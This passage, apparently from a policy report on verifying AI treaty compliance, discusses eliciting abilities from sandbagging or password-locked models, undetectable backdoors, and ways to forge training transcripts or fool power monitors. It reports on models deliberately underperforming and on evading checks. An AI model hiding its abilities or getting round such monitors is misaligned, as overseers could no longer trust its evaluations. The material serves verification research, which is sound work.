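Niyigaba and colleagues retrain only some of a model's attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. They choose the heads that become less coordinated with related heads when the model sandbags. They say this recovers most of the ability in the two locked models, but prefilling and worked examples did about as well or better on those models without any training.

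The gap between the studies is partly due to which models they tested. Le and colleagues compared grafting with fine-tuning only on the eleven models they had locked themselves. They reported results for grafting but not fine-tuning on the released models, so the two studies never fine-tuned the same locked model.

The training examples probably matter more. Niyigaba and colleagues took all their examples from MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and also tuned each method's settings on it. Le and colleagues appear to have trained and tested on questions from the same dataset. According to Le and colleagues, the released models had been locked with questions about hazardous subjects. If such a lock covers little else, training on general-knowledge examples would not remove it, just as reasoning and coding examples had no effect on Oak's hacking.

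Another of Niyigaba and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They used a prompt to make a 24-billion-weight Mistral model underperform on everything, and fine-tuning it on four MMLU examples also raised its WMDP score, from about 25% to 59%. But the explanation cannot be complete, because the same general-knowledge examples worked well on one of the circuit-broken models. The results also varied widely between repetitions. For the first locked model, the standard deviation over five trials was 17 points, so a single trial could have been misleading.

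The two studies also use different measures, with Le and colleagues reporting the share of the gap recovered and Niyigaba and colleagues reporting accuracy. An accuracy of 52% could be nearly full recovery for a model that gets 55% with its password. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to use both training recipes on the same locked models and report both measures.

Until then, an examiner should keep searching if fine-tuning fails. They should train the model on examples from the banned task, repeat the training several times, and report the highest score that any method reaches on fresh questions. The control models need the same attempts, because the best score from many attempts is higher than a typical score even for a harmless model.

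### Hidden behaviour that may be undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, hidden behaviour can be undetectable even to an examiner who has all the weights. The paper studies classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. It shows that a dishonest developer can keep a secret way of changing a classifier's decisions. For some simple types of network, no efficient program can tell the result from an honestly trained classifier, even with the weights and the training data.

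The proof assumes, as modern encryption does, that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. It covers networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to networks with many layers. It shows that even someone with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell the two kinds of network apart by examining their descriptions. But its proof requires that the first layer consist of random numbers that training never changes, that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers.

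*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) also covers language models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, its methods are far too slow to be practical, and even the honest models it uses for comparison must contain deliberately scrambled parts, unlike ordinary models.

None of these results shows that a government could hide expertise in weapons chemistry inside a normal frontier model. The hidden mechanisms built by Goldwasser and colleagues and by Bogdanov and colleagues are much narrower than such expertise. Goldwasser and colleagues' mechanism changes a classifier's decision on inputs the developer chooses, while Bogdanov and colleagues' lets the developer find very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same.

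Fine-tuning might also disrupt a hidden mechanism. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that one of their mechanisms survives further training, but they proved it undetectable only to someone without the weights. Whether a mechanism can survive further training and also be undetectable to someone with the weights is an open question. Still, their results mean that no examiner can promise to find everything. One remedy they discuss is to check the training itself, including the random numbers it starts from. A treaty agency could supply those numbers for declared runs, but only before training began.

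### How much a success or a failure proves

If the unmodified deposited model completes the banned task on new problems, it can almost certainly do the task. If it succeeds only after retraining, the strength of the evidence depends on the controls. Suppose it improves more than all of 19 comparable control models, which would happen at most 5% of the time if it were like them. If the method also uncovers three-quarters of hidden abilities, the likelihood ratio is 15, enough to raise a suspicion of 10% to about 63%. The suspicion would rise further if the model also outperformed additional controls or if a second task gave the same result.

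Failing to find a prohibited capability is weaker evidence than finding one. Fine-tuning worked on all eleven of Le and colleagues' password-locked models, but with so few models, the true failure rate could still be as high as 24% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a failed search would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.24 and would lower a 10% suspicion only to about 2.6%. This assumes the government used the same kind of lock as the researchers. If it used a stronger defence, such as circuit-breaking, the examiner might fail almost every time, and a failed search would be close to uninformative.

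Finding an ability does not show when the model acquired it, which could have been during pretraining or in last month's fine-tuning. This matters if the treaty bans only abilities developed after it took effect. An older checkpoint with a registered hash would help, since any ability found in it must be at least as old as the checkpoint. The examiner would have to use the same elicitation on both models, because an ability might be hidden in one but easy to elicit from the other.

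The finding also does not show intent. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer can cause sandbagging by accident, for instance by trying to remove a dangerous ability with a method that only hides it. In that case, a government could truthfully say that it had tried to comply. Accident is a harder explanation to defend if the model regains the ability only when a particular string appears in the prompt, but finding the string does not identify who made it a trigger or why.

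The last complication is that many abilities, including hacking, depend on the software around the model, which gives it tools, stores its notes and lets it try again after mistakes. Oak hacked well when its list of tools was indented by two spaces, but underperformed with the usual four. Taylor and colleagues also dropped tic-tac-toe for two models, because the models often ran out of time and the results could depend on the speed of the computer.

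An examiner with better software than the inspected party could demonstrate an ability the party never had in practice, and one with worse software could miss an ability the party used every day. The examiner's report should list the tools, time limit and number of attempts beside every score. If the party's own software is available, the examiner should repeat the tests with it.

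## How weights compare with logs, declarations and hardware records

Weights are stronger evidence than paper records of what a model can do, because the examiner can run the model. A government can write any number it likes in a declaration, but it can't easily invent a working model. Weights usually lose this advantage when the dispute is about how the model was trained. In the hypothetical case, estimating training compute from the model's performance gave a likelihood ratio of 3.9 at best, and no test of the weights can prove that a developer left a text out of the training data. Records made during training can be better evidence of both compute and training data, if the developer could not rewrite them later and the examiner can check them against something else.

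### Declarations and training logs

The inspected government writes its own declaration and can falsify it by entering a different number. The declaration is still useful because it commits the government to one account that other evidence can contradict.

Training logs contain more detail. Every few steps, the training software records the time, the step number, the loss and the learning rate. A developer can edit the log in minutes, or produce a convincing one by running a smaller job. Sending the agency a hash of the log every day would expose later edits, but not entries that were false from the start. The examiner can also compare the log with saved checkpoints. If the log gives a loss on held-out texts at step 50,000, the checkpoint from that step should have the same loss on those texts.

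### DeepSeek's declared training cost

In December 2024, DeepSeek published a report on V3, the model from which it made R1, giving outsiders a chance to test a declaration in public. DeepSeek declared 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, and put the cost at about $5.6 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Many American observers found this cost implausibly low. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said in January 2025 that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100 chips, which it could not discuss because of US export controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

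The declared figures can be checked against each other. V3's weights are public, so anyone can confirm that it has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion for each token. The usual formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing this by the declared chip-hours gives 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second per chip. An H800 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so these figures imply that the chips ran at about 33% of their peak speed. This percentage, called utilisation, is believable. Google reported 46% for its PaLM model in 2022, and ByteDance reported 55% in 2024 for a run on more than 12,000 chips. If DeepSeek had declared a tenth of the hours, the utilisation would have come out above 300%, which is impossible.

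But DeepSeek supplied both the token count and the hours, and tripling both would leave the utilisation unchanged. Tripling only the tokens would raise it to 98% of the 16-bit peak, but even that might not expose a lie, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high.

Much of the argument was also about a quantity that DeepSeek had not declared. The company had stated that its figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. A company with 50,000 chips could have supplied 2.79 million chip-hours in just over two days, so the declaration could be true even if Wang was right about the chips. A treaty declaration would have to state exactly what it includes, especially because the draft treaty counts large searches over training settings.

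### Re-running parts of the training

A training transcript lets an examiner check a run without repeating all of it. Jia and colleagues proposed the first version, proof-of-learning, in 2021 for developers who wanted to prove that they had trained a model themselves. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the harder problem of proving which data went into a model, which it calls proof-of-training-data. This is harder because a government hiding a violation might be willing to pay more for a fake transcript than real training would cost, while someone falsely claiming to have trained a model would gain little by doing so.

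The developer hands over the data, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints. Choi and colleagues tried this with a GPT-2 model of 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments.

The first check is to re-run a segment. The examiner starts from one checkpoint, trains on the listed data in the listed order, and compares the result with the next checkpoint in the transcript:

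error = distance between the re-run and the reported checkpoint ÷ average distance that the two moved from the starting checkpoint

Suppose the reported checkpoint is 10 units from the previous one, the examiner's re-run ends 10.4 units from that same previous one, and the two end points are 0.5 units apart. The error is 0.5 divided by the average distance of 10.2, or about 5%. Chips round differently from one run to the next, so the error is never exactly zero, and the examiner has to repeat honest segments to learn how much error is normal. If the deposit in the hypothetical case came with 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, re-running ten segments would take about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the draft treaty's reporting threshold. But the developer would have to store the optimizer state with each checkpoint, which adds up to several petabytes.

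Re-running alone is easy to fool. A developer could claim that the run began at the finished weights, or at "random" weights chosen to lie close to them. It could also design training examples that push the weights wherever it likes. The second check therefore takes the choice of starting point away from the developer. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes together with a number of its own choosing, and hashes the result:

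seed = H(H(item 1), H(item 2), …, H(last item), chosen number)

A public formula turns this seed into both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter of one document completely changes both, so the developer can't work backwards from a finished model to a dataset that would explain it. Choi and colleagues argue that this also rules out the forging described in the chapter before last, which relies on picking replacement batches after the real training. Their statistical test can only identify which segment a document belongs to, not its place within the segment. The developer can vary the chosen number to run several experiments on the same data, but this also gives it about 4 billion seeds to choose from. A treaty agency could prevent this choice by supplying the number itself.

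In the hypothetical case, this check would expose a hidden first stage of training, because the first checkpoint would not match the weights that the seed produces. The check does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data, so nobody can hash that data in advance.

The third check uses the model's short-term memory. A model's advantage on text it trained on, which membership inference relies on, is largest just after the training and then fades. Choi and colleagues measure it as follows:

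memory = average loss on held-out texts − loss on the training text

For each segment, the examiner computes this value at the surrounding checkpoints. In an honest run, the average peaks at the checkpoint immediately after the segment. The effect was clearer in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 1 billion weights, but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is small. A sample of 1% of the texts is enough, so the examiner can check every segment. The memory and seed checks together take about 1.3% of the original training compute, excluding re-runs.

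The same measurements can show whether a developer skipped some of the data it listed. The examiner measures how much the model's memorization of each text rose during that text's training segment, then finds the level below which 10% of held-out texts fall. If 2% of the listed texts fall below that level, at most about 2/10, or 20%, of them can have been missing from training. If 9% fall below it, the developer may have skipped up to 90%, and the examiner should re-run the segment.

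### Attacks on a transcript

Choi and colleagues simulated four ways of cheating on their GPT-2 runs:

| Attack | What the developer does | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another, hiding the second run's early data | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of data from before the join |
| Interpolation | Invents checkpoints by mixing earlier and final weights, so that there is no jump | No fresh memory at the invented checkpoints, even with 1% of the data |
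| Data addition | Trains on extra, unlisted data | Re-running the segment, with a jump in the weights to show which one |
| Data subtraction | Lists data that it did not use | The test for skipped data, then a re-run |

The interpolation attack also shows why logs are weak evidence on their own. Choi and colleagues chose the mixtures so that the invented checkpoints had an ordinary-looking loss curve.

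Data addition matters most in the hypothetical case. The memory test can't detect it, because the examiner doesn't have the unlisted texts. Re-running a segment detected it when the researchers added 5% of data from a different source, or 50% from the same source, to that segment alone. If the developer spread the 13 trillion undeclared tokens that the accusation implies over the whole run, re-running any one segment should reveal them. A small addition is far harder to find. If 3 of 1,000 segments contain forbidden text and the examiner re-runs 10 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the three is about 3%. A developer can also remove some listed data from the same segments, so that the jump in the weights no longer reveals which segments were altered.

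Choi and colleagues say that their method can't catch small insertions, such as a backdoor, or small direct changes to the weights. They also warn that a developer might combine attacks, or hide a large change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reported.

### What has followed

Later work moved the checks into the training run. *PoTS* (2025) describes a protocol in which an auditor checks individual training steps against the declared recipe, partly by measuring how sensitive the model's output layer is to small changes in its input. The protocol greatly reduced the success of backdoors planted in up to 10% of the training data.

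*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most complete system. A program running beside the training records every update. Each record contains hashes of the data batch and the optimizer state, and fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. The fingerprint after one update must match the fingerprint before the next, so a developer can't slip an unrecorded update in between. The program signs the records in a chain and re-runs about 1% of the updates, chosen at random.

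Re-running 1% of updates would catch at least one of 300 falsified updates about 95% of the time, but at least one of five only about 5% of the time. Liu and Sharma tested models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. With the largest, split between two chips, their system lengthened training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. They also tried to change a model's behaviour on chosen texts without changing its fingerprint, but the fingerprint still detected every modified model. They criticise the memory test because it doesn't reliably catch added data, a weakness that led Choi and colleagues to use re-running for that attack.

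For a treaty, the weak point is the program that signs the records. It runs on the developer's machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot extract its code or imitate it. They designed the system to help researchers trust each other's published results, and the assumption may be reasonable there. A government with an intelligence service would try much harder to break the program, so it would have to run on hardware that both sides control.

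*Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a review of fully open language models, concludes that proof-of-learning is not robust enough and that cryptographic proofs of training take too much computation. The deposit has 500 billion weights. The review reports that developers have verified training effectively for models of about 1 billion weights, but that the methods are not yet efficient enough for the largest models.

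### Records from chips and networks

A transcript covers only the run that the developer declares. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed having chips record evidence of other runs. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would copy the part of a model's weights in its memory and compute a hash of it. The owner would keep the copy, and the chip would keep the hash. If inspectors later found a hash, the owner would have to produce the matching weights and a transcript that leads to them. If the owner had neither, inspectors would have reason to suspect an undeclared run.

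Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. Shavit's formula assumes that each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days and that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days. For an owner with 100,000 chips as fast as an H100 and a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the formula gives about 7,600 chip inspections a year. This estimate applies to runs of at least twice the ceiling, since snapshots from early in a run prove nothing.

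A state could disable the software by physically tampering with a chip, so inspectors would also look for damage. The state could also arrange with the chipmaker to ship chips with a hidden flaw, or claim that some chips only do other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit left the most important step, a transcript check that can withstand a well-funded state, as an open problem. Choi's tests, which Shavit helped to develop, partly address this problem.

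In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. These processors could sign statements about their chips' work and combine them into one claim, for example that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number.

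One way to build such a total is a FLOP receipt, a signed count of operations that travels with the data. When a chip passes results to another, its guard processor attaches the number of operations that went into them, and the next guard adds its own. Simply adding receipts together would count shared work twice. If two chips each continue from the same weights, which have a receipt for 100 units, and perform 5 and 7 more, the combined total should be 112, not 212. The receipts must therefore identify the earlier work as well as count it. Weights loaded from an unguarded chip would have no receipt, so the treaty would need a rule for them. Someone with a stolen key could also sign false receipts, and according to MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods, current chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a key.

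Network taps record the traffic between chips. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could add taps to existing data centres, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches an untested design for a gateway that captures a cluster's traffic for later checking. Physical limits on traffic might be simpler. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links within each group but very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a chatbot's answers, but not the constant exchange of weight updates needed to train a model across many groups.

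### Power measurements

Power meters are less intrusive than taps because they reveal nothing about the content of the work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, ran a language model of 168 million weights, trained it openly, or trained it while disguising the work in one of five ways. Kimpson then built a detector using recordings of the declared work, with no examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In continuous use, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

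The recording of the declared work is the obvious target for a cheat, because the program sets its alarm level from that recording and training during it raises the level. Kimpson found that adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to 28 minutes of recording made the program miss every window of the best-disguised training. The program raised no extra false alarms, so inspectors would have noticed nothing. It also still flagged more than 99% of openly run training, so a test with such training would not have revealed the fault. Inspectors must therefore make sure that the operator cannot train during the recording, and must also test the monitor with disguised training.

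An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Scientific computing set it off, and so did training whose results Kimpson threw away. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) derive an upper limit on how much computation could be hidden within a given power record. According to Kimpson, the limit is much tighter if the examiner can re-run the declared work. Energy measurements taken outside the building are cruder. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect a data centre's total energy use to reveal only large violations, and note that a state could hide the demand by building the centre inside a power plant.

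### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting combines these records. The data centre lists everything its chips did, inspectors re-run a random sample of the listed work, and the operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow an illegal run.

Utilisation is the main source of uncertainty. If the examiner assumes H100-speed chips and 40% utilisation, the declared 8 × 10^23 FLOP should have taken about 556,000 chip-hours. The rival's imagery suggests three times that, or 1.67 million. At 30% to 55% utilisation, the chips could have performed between 1.8 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^24 operations in those chip-hours. The whole range is above the ceiling, so this estimate is much more informative than any based on the weights. To reconcile the imagery with its declaration, the government would have to show that the run achieved only 13% utilisation, or that the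 chips spent the other 1.1 million chip-hours on something else.

The government could keep utilisation at 13% on purpose by running wasteful code, such as code that does every calculation twice. Baker and colleagues list duplicated operations as a problem for compute accounting, along with the difficulty of working out the best utilisation a given workload could have reached. If the examiner has the transcript, they can rerun a segment on the same type of chip and time it. If it runs at 40%, the government has to explain why the original was three times slower.

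Accounting works much less well for a large data centre. At 55% utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 505,000 chip-hours. A centre with 1,000 chips supplies 720,000 chip-hours in a month, so inspectors would have to verify about 30% of them to rule out such a run. A centre with 100,000 chips supplies 72 million, so they would have to verify more than 99%. At the larger centre, a 1% error in the power readings would be enough to hide a violation.

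### Staff testimony

Training a large model takes many engineers, and some of them will know whether a declaration is false. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying for verified information and cite the US securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties. Merrill Lynch paid a $415 million settlement in 2016 for misusing customer funds, and three people who had reported the misuse later shared $83 million. A government could block such reports by threatening staff or keeping the team small, so Wasil and colleagues also propose regular in-person interviews.

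A loyal engineer may repeat a prepared story to hide a violation, and a rival state might pay a witness to invent one. Interviewing people separately can reveal contradictions, but details the examiner can test are more useful. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Staff can also describe intent, which the weights reveal very little about.

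### Which evidence answers which question

The table uses the labels from the first chapter. It assumes that the agency received hashes of the checkpoints and transcript during the run, and that the inspected party could not tamper with the chips' records or the power sensors. "Opened weights" means the final weights, plus an earlier model or hash where the entry mentions one.

| Question | Opened weights | Declarations and logs | Checkpoints with transcript | Chip and network records | Power | Staff testimony |
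|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Establish that the file is unchanged, with an earlier hash | Uninformative | Support a match with the declared run | Could establish which weights a chip held | Uninformative | Supports |
| Ancestry | Support a link, if the examiner has the parent | Uninformative | Could establish a random start | Support | Uninformative | Supports, and may name the parent |
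| Fine-tuning | Establish a change from an earlier model | Uninformative | Support, but miss small additions | Support | Supports undeclared work of some kind | Supports, and may give the purpose |
| Compute | Weak support at best | Uninformative | Support a total for that run | Support a total for all runs | Supports a rough total | Supports |
| Data | Establish use of a planted marker, never absence | Uninformative | Support, but miss small additions | Support, if taps captured the data | Uninformative | Supports, and may name the source |
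| Capability | Establish an ability, never its absence | Support, through internal test results | Support a date for the ability | Uninformative | Uninformative | Supports, and may reveal a trigger |

The most valuable pairing is a series of checkpoints with its transcript. Without the transcript, a party could have mixed some of the checkpoints together afterwards. If the examiner has only the transcript, checking anything means repeating the whole run, which takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. With both, the examiner can test any segment on its own, so a forger has to make every segment pass.

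Checking transcripts against chip snapshots can catch a party that hands over an honest transcript of the wrong run. A snapshot that matches no checkpoint in any declared transcript is evidence of an undeclared model.

Planted markers can help detect small additions to the training data that a transcript check could miss. If the examiner finds a marker in the weights that appears nowhere in the declared data, the transcript is almost certainly incomplete, even if every segment the examiner re-ran was correct.

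Testimony is most useful when it gives the examiner something to test in the weights. A search of the weights may never find a backdoor's trigger phrase, but an engineer who knows the phrase can tell the examiner. If the phrase makes the model behave as the engineer predicted, and does not do the same to control models, the finding no longer depends on whether anyone believes the engineer.

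## Turning mixed results into a finding both sides can check

An examiner who has weights, records and witnesses must combine them into one finding, and the accused government will attack the weakest step in the reasoning. A second invented dispute shows where the weak steps are. A government declares a dense model with 70 billion weights, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens using 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A rival then produces another file of 70 billion weights, which it says an engineer smuggled out of the government's laboratory. The rival claims that this model was secretly trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would put it at six times the ceiling. It also claims that the deposited model is a lightly retrained copy of the smuggled one, which lets the government use the banned model openly.

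### The calculation from start to finish

Before the custodian opens the deposit, the accusation has a 20% probability of being true, based on other evidence. The examiner then runs a lineage test on the two files and gets a match. In earlier trials, the test recognised 95 of 100 modified copies and raised no false alarms on 300 unrelated models, so its false-positive rate is probably no higher than 1%.

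In 1,000 disputes like this one, 200 accusations would be true and 800 false. The test would report a match in 190 of the true cases and 8 of the false ones, so 190 of the 198 matches, or about 96%, would be correct.

But the 300 unrelated models came from other developers, with their own data and software. The accused government's engineers may reuse the same random starting weights in every project, which could make models they trained separately look related. To check, the examiner has them train 30 pairs of small models with their usual software, and the test wrongly reports a match for three pairs. At a false-positive rate of 10%, 80 of the false accusations would also produce a match, so only 190 of 270 matches, about 70%, would be correct. With only 30 pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 27% (at 95% confidence), so the probability that the accusation is true could be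 anywhere from 92% down to 47%.

Neither rate accounts for a match that the accuser faked. The lineage score doesn't show which model came first, so a rival whose spies had stolen the deposited model could pass off a retrained copy as the original. Suppose this happens in 5% of false accusations. A forged file would always match, so about 6% of false accusations would produce a match, even with a test error rate of 1%. The probability that an accusation is true given a match would then fall from 96% to 80%.

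| What the examiner assumes | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate of 1% | 95 | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| False-positive rate of 1%, forgery in 5% of false accusations | 16 | 46% | 80% | 94% |
| False-positive rate of 10% | 9.5 | 33% | 70% | 90% |
| False-positive rate of 10%, forgery in 5% of false accusations | 6.6 | 26% | 62% | 87% |

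The governments can use the same table even if they disagree about the starting probability. A disagreement about the rows is more productive, because more comparison models or better evidence about the smuggled file could settle it.

### Results that share an assumption

Suppose the examiner runs a second test, on how the spread of the weights changes from layer to layer. It has the same error rates as the first and also gives a match. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios, 95 × 95, gives about 9,000 and a probability of 99.96%. But multiplying is valid only if the tests' errors are independent, and these are not, because a forged file would pass both. If 5% of false accusations involve a forged file, the second match raises the probability only from 80% to 82%. A hundred more tests on the same two files could not raise it above about 83%.

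Tests can also share other assumptions, for example by relying on the same comparison models. The rival's satellite images and smuggled file both depend on the rival's honesty. A new result adds little if its source could be wrong for the same reason as the earlier ones. For example, forgery would become a very unlikely explanation if a chip in the government's own data centre had recorded a hash that matched the smuggled weights.

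Results can also conflict. Suppose the deposited model does about as well on benchmarks as its declared compute would suggest. If 80% of honestly declared models score like this, but only 20% of copies from a much larger run do, the likelihood ratio is 0.25, and the probability that the model is a copy falls from 80% to 50%. But a government hiding a violation has a reason to make the model underperform. If that raised the 20% to 50%, the probability would fall only to 71%.

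Finally, suppose power meters installed by the treaty agency show enough unexplained chip-hours for the alleged run. If that happens in 60% of true cases and 15% of false ones, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 91%. If the lineage test's false-positive rate is 10%, the same steps give 80%. The examiner can defend the lineage figures with trials, but the shares for forgery and deliberate under-performance are guesses, and the report has to separate the tested figures from the guesses.

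Whether 80% or 91% is enough for a finding of violation is a political decision. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI governance, gives an example from the nuclear test ban negotiations. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over on-site inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a seismological calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

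### Agreeing on the tests in advance

A government that dislikes a result will dispute the method, so the parties should agree on tests and thresholds before there is a result. Agreeing in advance also guards against chance matches, which become more likely with every extra test. The examiner should file a hash of the test code, the thresholds and the list of comparison models before the custodian opens the deposit. The examiner can use tests devised later to decide where to look next, but should leave them out of the calculation.

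Daley recommends that such testing use agreed assumptions about what a cheater can do, disclosed funding, independent replication and confidence intervals. He wants joint testing to begin before governments settle into negotiating positions, because otherwise treaty opponents can raise a new technical objection each time agreement comes close. His model is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He argues that two decades is too long for AI and suggests short rounds of testing that could start as parallel national or unofficial exercises.

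Blind trials would make the error rates more credible. A neutral laboratory could train a set of models, some modified copies and some independent, and deposit a hash of the answer key. Teams from both governments would then apply the agreed test without knowing the answers. The set should include hard cases, such as models that share starting weights or training data, and copies whose makers tried to lower the lineage score. Each government should also submit models meant to fool the other's team. The auditing game on sandbagging used a similar design.

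The main obstacle is the number of models needed. Showing that a false-positive rate is no higher than 1% takes about 300 unrelated models without a false alarm. Training 300 models like the declared one would take about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, 180 times the ceiling for a single run. Training 300 models of 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens each would take about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and each run would be far below the draft treaty's reporting threshold. The examiner would then have to assume that the error rate is the same at 70 billion weights. Repeating the trial at several smaller sizes would at least show whether the rate changes with size.

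Both governments should also be able to re-run the tests from the actual inspection inside the secure room. A lineage score is a fixed calculation on two files, so programs the two sides wrote separately should give the same answer apart from rounding. Retraining a model to bring out hidden abilities gives a slightly different result each time, so for those tests the parties have to agree on the number of repetitions and an acceptable margin.

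The dispute over Solar Open shows how much access to records can help. One day after the accusation, Upstage's chief executive presented training logs and checkpoints to about 70 industry and government officials, while about 2,000 people watched online, Digital Today reported. The accuser apologised the following day. He said he had gone public before doing further internal checks and cross-verification because people were discussing the model at a national level, according to Asia Business Daily. A government would not broadcast its training logs, but a treaty could require an accuser to have the agency repeat its analysis before going public.

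### What the examiner's report should contain

The report has to let a sceptical reader find the step they disagree with and see how much it matters. For the dispute over the 70-billion-weight model, the main entries might look like this:

| Entry | Content in the invented dispute |
|---|---|
| Claim | The deposited model is a modified copy of the smuggled one. |
| Test | Lineage score above a threshold fixed before the deposit was opened, with the hash of the code |
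| Comparison models | 300 unrelated models from other developers; 30 pairs trained with the accused government's software |
| Error rates | Detected 95 of 100 copies; 0 of 300 and 3 of 30 false alarms, with the range of uncertainty for each |
| Alternative explanations examined | Reused starting weights (possible); a shared public ancestor (no match with any public model of the same shape); forgery by the accuser (not excluded) |
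| Not tested | How much compute produced the smuggled model; whether the accused government has other copies |

The last row matters because the 96% was only the probability of copying. If there were only a 90% chance that the smuggled model had exceeded the ceiling, the probability that the whole accusation is true would be about 86%.

Who signs the report will affect how other governments receive it. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while treaties with many parties used inspectors from an international institution about 47% of the time. The paper argues that other states find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. An agreement between only the United States and China would probably follow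 the two-party pattern, so the right to re-run tests would matter even more.

A detailed report can also disclose secrets. A verdict of "match" or "no match" reveals one bit, and a score between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimal places, reveals at most seven. The 70 billion weights take up about 1.1 trillion bits, so nobody could rebuild the model from either result. But Baker and colleagues warn that an output of a few kilobytes could leak algorithms or small amounts of training data. Even a result that clears the government can reveal something, because showing that both files descend from a public model also shows which one the government built on.

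An accuser could also use the comparisons to spy. If it is allowed to submit any file as a suspected parent, it can design files to probe the deposited weights and learn a little from each score. Limiting the number of files and fixing the list in advance would prevent most of this. Daley points out that results can also leak information in combination. A series of routine compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival can store the reports until it has better tools for analysing them. For sensitive tests, he proposes a panel that has security clearance or that both sides trust. The panel would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and uncertainty ranges.

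### The uranium particles in Iran

Nuclear inspectors have already had to explain sound physical evidence to governments that disagreed about what it meant. Between March and June 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, took samples at Iran's new pilot enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran said that it had never enriched uranium and that no nuclear material had entered the plant before the first samples were taken. But *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), one of a series of IAEA reports with that title, states that the samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium.

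That August, Iran attributed the particles to contaminated centrifuge parts it had bought abroad. This contradicted its earlier account of a home-grown programme that began in 1997. It now said it had decided to enrich uranium in 1985 and had received foreign drawings around 1987. The new explanation was plausible, but Iran's change of story gave reason to doubt it.

By November 2004, inspectors had taken about 300 samples. Parts made in Iran carried mostly low-enriched uranium, while imported parts carried both low-enriched and highly enriched particles, which fitted Iran's explanation. But information from the country where most of the parts originated suggested that some of the highly enriched particles had come from somewhere else. The IAEA's report that month concluded that the data "tends, on balance, to support" Iran's account of much of the contamination. It did not rule out secret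 enrichment in Iran, undeclared imports of uranium, or contaminated equipment from sources unknown to the inspectors.

Progress depended on material from outside Iran. In May 2005, another member state gave the IAEA centrifuge parts for comparison, and by early August the tests supported a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles (IAEA, September 2005). The United States had alleged that Iran made the material itself (Associated Press, Los Angeles Times, 2005). Early the next year, the IAEA (2006) was still investigating the low-enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones. In November 2007, more than four years after the first results, it had yet to examine the role of a technical university where inspectors had found contamination.

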